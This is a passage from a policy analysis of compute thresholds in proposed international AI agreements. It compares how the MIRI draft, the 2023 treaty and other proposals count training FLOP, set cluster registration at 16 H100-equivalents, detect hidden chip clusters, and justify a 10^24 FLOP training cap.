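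Because the MIRI draft takes the higher figure, a developer can't perform more operations before reaching the monitoring threshold by using numbers with fewer bits. That seems right, because the difference would be large. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running in an 8-bit format at half their rated speed would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. If only 16-bit equivalents counted, the same chips could run for 14.6 days and perform twice as many operations before reaching the threshold.

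Evidence also suggests that the number of operations matters more than their precision. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The European Commission therefore counts all operations equally. The MIRI draft does the same for operations of 16 bits or fewer but counts each 32-bit operation twice, which is harder to justify. The double counting makes little practical difference because developers now do nearly all the heavy arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer.

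Models with 1-bit parameters raise a harder problem because they replace many multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations a developer actually performs, but they also suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models, a figure they derive from the energy the operations use. An addition is still an operation, so removing the multiplications should reduce the count by half at most. A treaty that accepted 0.16 would let developers train these models almost 40 times as much as others.

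### What counts as one run

The 2023 treaty does not define a training run. Its thresholds apply to AI systems and depend on "the compute required to develop" them. That phrase could mean the number of operations a developer used or the minimum needed.

The MIRI draft is much more precise. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whatever the method. The definition expressly includes:

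- pre-training
- fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data
- reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and learns from a score
- self-play, in which it learns by playing against itself
- large searches for good training settings, if they update parameters.

Writing a better prompt changes no parameters, so it is not training.

The definition leaves some doubt about where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer tests 100 combinations of settings by training a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP for each. If the search is a single run, as the list suggests, it uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is illegal. If each test is a separate run, each one is far below the cap.

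The draft also applies its caps to runs rather than models and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could pre-train a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then do five rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each. The total is 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but no run exceeds its own cap. Inspectors could refuse to approve the post-training rounds because each is above 10²² FLOP, but they could not do so if the developer kept every round below that threshold.

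*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found the same weakness in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold. The EU's AI Act avoids this by counting the "cumulative" computation that went into a model. Adding "cumulative" to the MIRI draft would largely solve the problem.

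### Models from before the agreement

The MIRI draft's lower cap of 10²³ FLOP covers all further training of models that predate the agreement, even if the developer had stopped halfway through pre-training. In explaining this rule, Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so governments cannot realistically stop people from using them. But governments can still prevent large modifications, because those take a lot of hardware. Without the rule, an owner could use up to another 10²⁴ FLOP to train one of these models further and describe it as more pre-training.

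A cap of 10²³ FLOP would stop some kinds of post-training that are now common. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1% of its pre-training compute but more than three times the cap. They also report that about a fifth of the compute for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went to post-training. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its post-training would have used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the cap.

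Methods that use less compute would remain legal. AllenAI, an American research institute, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to adjust a 405-billion-parameter model to people's preferences, according to Erben and colleagues. A training run of that size would not even require approval.

Pistillo and Villalobos would set the limit in proportion to the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the computing already spent on the model. The figure comes from published experiments in which a model's error fell with roughly the 0.15th power of training compute. The random variation between results was about 1%, so they required a 2% improvement to be confident that a model had become more capable:

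(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

The model needs 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would leave up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning uncounted, which is 150 times what the MIRI draft permits.

The proportional rule suits a regulator who wants to ignore routine adjustments, but it gives the most freedom to owners of the most powerful models. It also assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as more pre-training, but Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original training compute. A fixed cap is safer for a treaty meant to stop old models from becoming much more capable.

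### Disputed operations

Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds ignore many techniques that improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on that essay, asks governments to define more clearly how to calculate and measure FLOP. Drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concede in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the counting rules need more work.

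The EU has since settled many of these questions for its own threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

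The guidelines are more lenient than researchers had urged. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argued in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all the resources they use to develop the final system, because any exclusion would give them an incentive to move work into the excluded category. The table compares the two approaches with the most likely reading of the MIRI draft.

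| Operations | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed to save memory | Count | Leave out | Count, as part of total operations |
| Abandoned experiments | Count | Leave out if they yield only lessons for people | Separate runs with their own caps |
| Training of models later merged | Count | Count | No rule for adding them up |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Count | Leave out | Separate run |
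| Generating text for training | Count | Count, unless the text is public | Count within reinforcement learning; otherwise unclear |

**Recomputation.** During training, chips store many intermediate results for the backward pass. A developer short of memory can delete them and calculate them again later. Recomputing all of them takes two more operations per parameter per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8 and DeepSeek-V3's total from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting these operations could therefore make any run between 7.5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP by the ordinary formula illegal. The Commission's exclusion makes more sense here, since the extra operations do not improve the model and counting them would penalise developers whose chips have less memory. Inspectors with access to the training code could check that the excluded operations really are recomputation.

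**Abandoned runs.** Developers try out many ideas on smaller models before a large run. Erben and colleagues would leave these experiments out of the count because they contribute more to general knowledge than to any one model, and the Commission takes a similar view. Casper and colleagues would include discarded branches, although they accept that it is often unclear which model the research belongs to. The question matters less for the MIRI draft, which would require approval for any experiment above 10²² FLOP, whether or not the developer keeps the result.

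A developer can merge several models into one by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computation. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would all comply with the MIRI draft, but the merged model would be the product of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the parts. Erben and colleagues would do the same, counting any shared starting model only once, but they warn that the total overstates the merged model's capabilities. For a model that uses existing models as specialised parts, they would count only the largest, and they admit that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule is the safer choice for a prohibition.

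**Distilled models.** In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate this can reduce the computing required by up to a factor of ten. Under the MIRI draft, a model from before the agreement could be used to train a new one with less than 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like a model trained with several times as much. The technical body could prevent this by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques, which are the only ones allowed in runs above 10²² FLOP.

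Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, which would put any student of a very large model over the cap. They note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, whose training is not included in the 3.3 × 10²⁴ figure. But they exempt resources that other developers have released openly, so a developer could use a powerful downloadable model as a teacher without adding that model's training to the count. The Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the teacher's training, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version does not.

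In reinforcement learning, a model may write many answers and learn from only a few. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and it requires the developer to count the operations used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. If the samples are equally long, generation takes 200 operations per parameter (100 × 2) for every 60 used in training (10 × 6), so the full count is more than four times the count for training alone.

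Generating training data can take far more operations than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on what the program had learned so far. They would not count the operations used to generate text that any model could reuse, since auditors may not be able to tell which model wrote it. Counting them would also give a company that generated the text a higher total than one that bought it.

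The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning and self-play as training runs, so it probably counts the operations used to generate answers and games. The draft should state this explicitly, because whether a run exceeds the post-training cap may depend on it. With the Commission's proportions, a run that uses 4 × 10²² FLOP to update parameters would use another 1.3 × 10²³ to generate text. The total of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP is 70% over the cap of 10²³, but the run would be well below the cap if generating text were not counted.

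## The size at which chip clusters must be registered

Inspectors can check a training run only if they know where the chips are, so the drafts that limit hardware set a minimum size for clusters that governments must supervise. The MIRI draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, the lowest threshold in any of the drafts. Critics have called it too strict and impossible to enforce.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

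Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips that together have more speed or memory than 16 H100s and that share a site, have links between machines totalling more than 25 Gbit/s, or work together on one job over a network. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 Gbit/s, so two hobbyists are unlikely to form a cluster by accident. The last condition covers people who deliberately use slower links, but an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing to apply it.

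Whether a cluster is covered does not depend on who owns the chips. If five companies each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same commercial data centre, the building contains a covered cluster, even though each company is well under the limit. This seems right for the rule's purpose, since whoever controls the building could connect the servers quickly.

The draft has no rule for a set of chips totaling exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Article II covers sets above 16, and Article V lets sets below 16 stay where they are. Two standard servers make exactly 16, so this case would come up often.

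### What governments and owners would have to do

"Registration" is a mild word for what follows. Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every covered cluster and put it in a facility they have declared to the coalition's technical body. In the same period they would submit a register that gives each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Several continuing duties follow:

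- Governments update the register at least every 90 days.
- They give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval.
- They treat broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.
- They keep the sites open to inspection and few enough to monitor. As an example of good access, the draft suggests that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

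Monitoring inside the facilities would be continuous. It could combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to check that the owner had described it honestly. If the technical body could not be confident that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off.

Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is and go on running existing models under supervision. A small cluster would usually have to move into a larger facility, and its owner would use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. A university laboratory with three H100 servers on site might find the change more of a burden.

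They want to move the chips because they doubt that anyone can monitor today's chips securely from a distance. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. Aguirre is more optimistic, arguing in *How to not build AGI* that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe a system in which chips in a large cluster would report their use to a remote "governor" and need its regular permission to continue computing, so the governor could stop them by withholding permission.

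Remote permission would be far cheaper than relocation and would disturb fewer people. Its main weakness is existing hardware because, as Scher and colleagues point out, owners who don't want to be monitored can decline to install the update. The disagreement is therefore partly about who might try to evade the rules. Remote permission might be enough to constrain a company that wants to keep its warranty, but probably not a government that has good engineers and controls the building where the chips are kept.

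### How the drafters arrived at 16

The main reason for the number is time. The formula for estimating a run from its hardware can be rearranged to show how long a cluster needs to reach a given total:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a peak speed of about 1,979 TFLOP/s. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, reaching the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

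The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes and adds the cap on post-training.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training cap) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 183 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
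| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The drafters intend the registration threshold to make a prohibited training run impractical. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s would have to run them on one job for two years to complete such a run, while someone with 100 would need only four months. The drafters accept that someone could still pass the monitoring threshold in secret.

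The argument for this threshold is weaker for post-training. Sixteen H100s can reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, which is too short to deter a determined owner. The memory condition limits the size of the model, but some methods save memory by adjusting only a small part of the model. To make the post-training cap as slow to reach as the training cap, the registration threshold would have to fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which no government could enforce.

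The two-year estimate also depends on assumptions about utilisation and chips. At 20% utilisation, the low end of the usual range, the run would take five years, and at 60% it would take 20 months. Newer chips could shorten it further. Seven B200s are just within both the speed and memory limits, and at half their peak speed in a 4-bit format they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a year, though a developer might not be able to train a good model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic.

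### Cost and the effect on small owners

Very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody would reach the threshold by keeping a few old games consoles. They also decided against a lower threshold because smaller clusters are harder to find.

The registration threshold probably won't affect hobbyists at home, but it could affect places with many computers. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At the lower ratio, 49 PCs in one building would exceed the threshold, and at the higher one it would take 161. A university computer room or an animation studio could have that many. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that was designed for other purposes but can be effectively repurposed. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex, which would have to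 specify whether these rooms are covered.

The $500,000 price will also fall. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware equivalent to 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary equipment unless limits on chip production kept prices up.

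### The same test applied to the other drafts

The time-to-cap test also allows a comparison with the other proposals, but their speed limits do not all restrict the same thing. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would require developers to report the computation used to train and operate models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It would also require remote permission for any closely linked cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Because this second rule applies to hardware, it covers both training and running models.

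Aguirre's higher figure, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, limits how fast a single AI system, meaning a group of connected networks and software, may compute as it produces its outputs. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would not be illegal in itself, and its owner could use it for several separate systems that each stayed below the cap. The cap also does not limit the size of a cluster used for training.

Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path*'s limits on processing speed as a licence requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a prohibition at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They do not distinguish between training models and running them. The comparison below assumes that both limits apply to clusters used for training.

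A chip running in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs as many operations per second as it would in 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. If the limits refer to 16-bit speeds, then under the same assumptions as before, the time needed to perform a given number of FLOP is that number divided by the speed limit.

| Speed limit | Time to the proposal's monitoring or licensing threshold | Time to its training cap |
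|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 16 H100-equivalents | 7.3 days (10²² FLOP) | 2 years (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) | 317 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, remote permission at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 32 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre, cap on running models at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 28 hours | 116 days |

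The last row only compares scale, because the cap does not apply to training. The 2023 treaty gives no hardware threshold to test. "Building the Pause Button" gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁵ FLOP as examples. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a registration threshold at that speed would not by itself prevent anyone from making a large run in secret.

The MIRI draft has the strictest registration threshold measured in chips, but the loosest relative to its own training cap. An unlicensed cluster under *A Narrow Path* could not reach that plan's cap within a human lifetime, and one under Aguirre's plan would need 32 years. The MIRI draft needs a low threshold because its training cap is low. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the other two plans' thresholds of 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would let unsupervised clusters finish a prohibited run in 116 days and 12 days,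 respectively.

The other two proposals each keep a constant ratio between total training compute and cluster speed. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the licensing speed would reach the licensing total in 3.2 years, and one running at the prohibited speed would reach the prohibited total in the same time. In Aguirre's proposal, both would take 116 days. Aguirre explains the lower pair of limits in a footnote, noting that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s, which would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in several months.

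The same footnote equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 100 B200s, worth around $5 million. That count is right only if the B200s' speed is measured in a faster number format than the H100s', because in 16-bit arithmetic it would take about 444 B200s to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

If the prohibition in *A Narrow Path* does apply to training clusters, it would also give other states time to react, because even the largest legal cluster would need three years to break the training cap. The MIRI draft does not ensure such a delay, because it sets no maximum size for a declared facility. If a government expelled the inspectors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would contain it. They add that other states could more easily disable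 chips whose location they know.

### Finding clusters of different sizes

A registration threshold is useful only if governments can find most of the clusters above it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly findable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW of electricity, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

Cooling equipment is the most telling sign of a large chip cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual in a satellite image. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster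 of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The experimental evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW. The sample had only four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and the program missed them all. Since no sites were between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range, which is about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

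Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little evidence supports the 10,000 figure, which rests on one open-research analysis. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding chip clusters. A data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power draw of a 100-chip cluster. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A government searching for 100-chip clusters would also have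 to rule out millions of ordinary commercial customers with similar power use.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these and leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

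They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is still worrying, because a million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000. If the chips were as fast as H100s, each site could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

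All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A state could put them inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy electricity use would seem normal, so Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state deliberately conceals its chips, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

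To find small clusters, investigators would have to rely on reporting rules, payments and police work. Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven methods would be at each cluster size, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one. They rate satellites as useless at 100 chips or fewer, and electricity monitoring as useless at 1,000 or fewer. At 16 chips, the methods they rate as very useful for a government searching its own territory are mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the black market could be important. They rate no method as even somewhat useful for finding a single chip.

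These ratings are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has tested most of the methods on AI chips. The draft is inconsistent about how fast the methods would work. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, but the phased search in the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. In two years, a hidden cluster of 90 H100-equivalents could complete five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

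Detection may matter less as time passes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they have to search only for the chips that already exist when the agreement begins. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so tracking new chips is much easier than searching for old ones, at least while the industry remains so concentrated.

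### Objections to the number

One reader of the draft argued that a threshold of 16 chips is too low and proposed about 64. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, and no such run had yet caused a catastrophe. The reader thought it would be enough if an unsupervised cluster needed 50 years to match one of these runs, even after a tenfold improvement in training methods. A cluster of roughly 64 chips meets that standard.

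One of the drafters replied that the disagreement comes mostly from the size of training run to be prevented. The draft is meant to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less than the reader's figure, and 64 H100s could finish one in six months. The drafter also thought the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the reader's answer to about 32 even with the reader's own target.

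The allowance for better methods is the weakest part of the case for 64. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in just over two years. A threshold of 64 could be safe for 50 years only if the draft's ban on research into better methods worked almost perfectly.

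The same trend is a problem for the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. To keep the same protection, the threshold would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. The drafters mention eight as a possible revision. *If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, already suggests in its version of the treaty that supervision should begin above eight of the most advanced chips from 2024. Eight H100s would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But NVIDIA also announced the B200 in 2024, and eight of those amount to 18 H100-equivalents, which would make the book's threshold slightly higher than the draft's.

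The registration threshold could be revised later. The head of the technical body could change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

The opposite worry is that governments could not enforce a registration threshold of 16 chips, let alone eight. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ FLOP, about a day's work for one H100. No inspectorate could prevent that, so this reader wanted a plan that did not depend on preventing it. Few people expect the requirement to be that low, but the reader is right that a plan should not depend on a rule governments cannot enforce, because such a rule mainly restrains people who would have obeyed it anyway.

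In explaining the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". It says it did not give much weight to ease of monitoring, which would favour higher limits. It argues that a prohibited training run on 16 H100s would take 730 days, longer than any run so far, and might be detected in that time.

That reply is only partly convincing. Two years gives a whistleblower or a suspicious neighbour plenty of time, but a longer run does not make a room with two servers easier to see. The reply also applies only to clusters that stay at the registration threshold. The more serious danger is a hidden cluster of 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. It could finish a prohibited run in four months at the smallest size or 28 hours at the largest, and satellites would probably miss it.

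A better argument for a low threshold, though the drafters do not make it in these terms, is that it makes violations easier to prove. Suppose the police find 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse. Under a threshold of 16, the owner has broken the rules whatever the chips were doing, and the police only have to count them. Under a threshold of 1,000, the police would have to prove that the owner was using the chips for a prohibited training run, perhaps from records the owner has already deleted. A threshold of 16 could therefore be useful even if governments never found most of the clusters just above it.

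## The argument for a training cap of 10^24 operations

The case for a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents depends on the training cap being justified. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is harmless, governments have little reason to look for clusters that would need two years to train one. Both treaty texts set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and both sets of drafters treat the figure as provisional. They give much stronger reasons for having a low cap than for choosing this specific number.

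### The 2023 treaty and its companion paper

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, describes the computation used to develop a system as an imperfect proxy for its capabilities. The treaty would prohibit systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹, but its articles contain no explanation of either number. Miotti expects the parties to lower the cap over time, as better methods let developers get more capability from less computation. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they need. Because nobody can tell before training whether a system will reach human level, in practice the treaty would restrict developers mainly through the cap.

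Miotti (2023) gives the reasons for the cap in *Taking control*, a companion paper written for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The argument starts from the importance of hardware to AI progress. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. By 2023 GPT-4 was scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Miotti adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which the paper describes as "around the size of ChatGPT".

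These were good reasons to worry about the frontier in 2023, but they don't justify 10²⁴ in particular. Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single H100 exceeds tenfold. The cap limits total operations, so comparing the two requires a length of time. A brain running at that speed for 30 years would perform about 10²³ operations, which is fairly close to the cap, but Miotti doesn't make this calculation, and an AI may need far more or far less training than a person. The exam scores come from a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the cap. Most AI projects are small, which would make the cap easy to adopt but doesn't show that it is needed.

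The comparison with ChatGPT is probably the real source of the number. OpenAI never published the training compute of the model behind the first ChatGPT, but that model descended from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. A cap of 10²⁴ would therefore have stopped development at around the level of the best-known AI product of the time.

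Miotti's *Taking control* would exempt one organisation from the cap, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would do all research above it and decide when to move it. The treaty text has no such exemption. In another slip, the paper reverses the risks of setting the cap badly, warning that somebody could build human-level AI outside the consortium if the cap is too low and that safe work would be delayed if it is too high.

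### Why the MIRI draft limits FLOP

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the same cap and argues for it much more fully. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would have cost about $1 million in 2025. At the same price per operation, the post-training limit would be about $100,000 and the monitoring threshold about $10,000. The 2023 treaty's regulated band would begin at about $1,000, so a student with a small grant could need a risk assessment and an outside audit.

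The drafters' argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can know what a model will be able to do before a developer has trained it.
2. Inspectors can measure FLOP in advance, and FLOP roughly tracks capability.
3. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need.
4. A training run that goes too far may do irreversible damage.
5. Training methods will improve before an agreement takes effect.

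The drafters would rather limit capability directly, but capability can only be tested once a model exists, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

Before large runs, AI companies make forecasts using scaling laws, which relate the amount of pre-training compute to the model's error in predicting text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives two reasons why these laws don't solve the problem. First, to learn from the error whether a model could, say, run a research project, a forecaster has to connect it to scores on a test of ability and then show that those scores reflect real-world performance, which is notoriously hard. Second, the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly.

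A developer can calculate the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run before it starts, so nobody should cross a FLOP limit by accident, as they might a capability limit. Inspectors can check the total from outside, and it also tracks what the run will cost. The weakness is that better data and algorithms can change how much capability a given number of operations produces. The drafters expect their ban on research into better methods to keep this relationship fairly stable. Their case for a FLOP cap therefore depends on that ban, which is a separate article of the agreement and harder to enforce.

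The argument about timing seems right, but it only shows that capability can't be the *sole* limit. The draft uses both compute and capability. Developers must submit to inspection if a training run uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body can then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited regardless of the model's abilities.

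### Why the number is low

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that "nobody knows" how high is too high. It cannot say how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

Setting the cap too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low, because there may be no chance to correct it. If the cap is too low, people go without useful systems until somebody raises it.

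Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a stop until the danger is easier to see. By then, they say, a dangerous model may already exist, and governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is far more intrusive. Chips would also have spread to more places, and states that had grasped the military importance of AI might have built secret facilities, which the drafters think probably don't exist today.

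Delay also weakens any fixed cap. The drafters assumed that their agreement would take effect one or two years after publication. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate they cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement took effect would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025.

### Do the premises lead to 10²⁴?

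Two of the five premises are reasons for choosing FLOP as the unit, and the other three are reasons for choosing a low figure. None of them contains a number, so a negotiator could accept all five and still propose a cap of 10²² or 10²⁵.

Suppose a negotiator thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous system is equally likely to fall in any of the ten factor-of-ten bands between 10²² and 10³² FLOP. Each tenfold cut in the cap then removes ten percentage points of risk. Lowering it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ removes 30 points, and lowering it again to 10²³ removes another ten. If caution justifies 10²⁴ over 10²⁵, it justifies 10²³ over 10²⁴ equally well, unless the further cut sacrifices more value. The drafters agree that too low a cap would sacrifice a great deal of value, but they never estimate how much each cut would lose, so their argument doesn't establish where to stop lowering the cap.

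The driving comparison also doesn't explain why the cap should be so far below existing training runs. Braking stops a car roughly where it is, but the largest known training run in 2025 used about 500 times the proposed cap. Some margin is justified because better methods would continue to improve AI systems even if training compute were capped. If methods improve by a factor of three per year, two years of improvement justifies a factor of nine, while a factor of 500 corresponds to almost six years. That might be a sensible margin for an agreement that could last for decades and whose research ban will surely fail to stop some research, but the draft doesn't make this argument.

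Scher and colleagues used the performance of the best current AI to estimate how much hardware appears safe, at least with the algorithms of mid-2025. They set the cap at 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a buffer in case methods improve. They chose 10²² for similar reasons. Models of that size had so far seemed innocuous, and no hobbyist would train one by accident.

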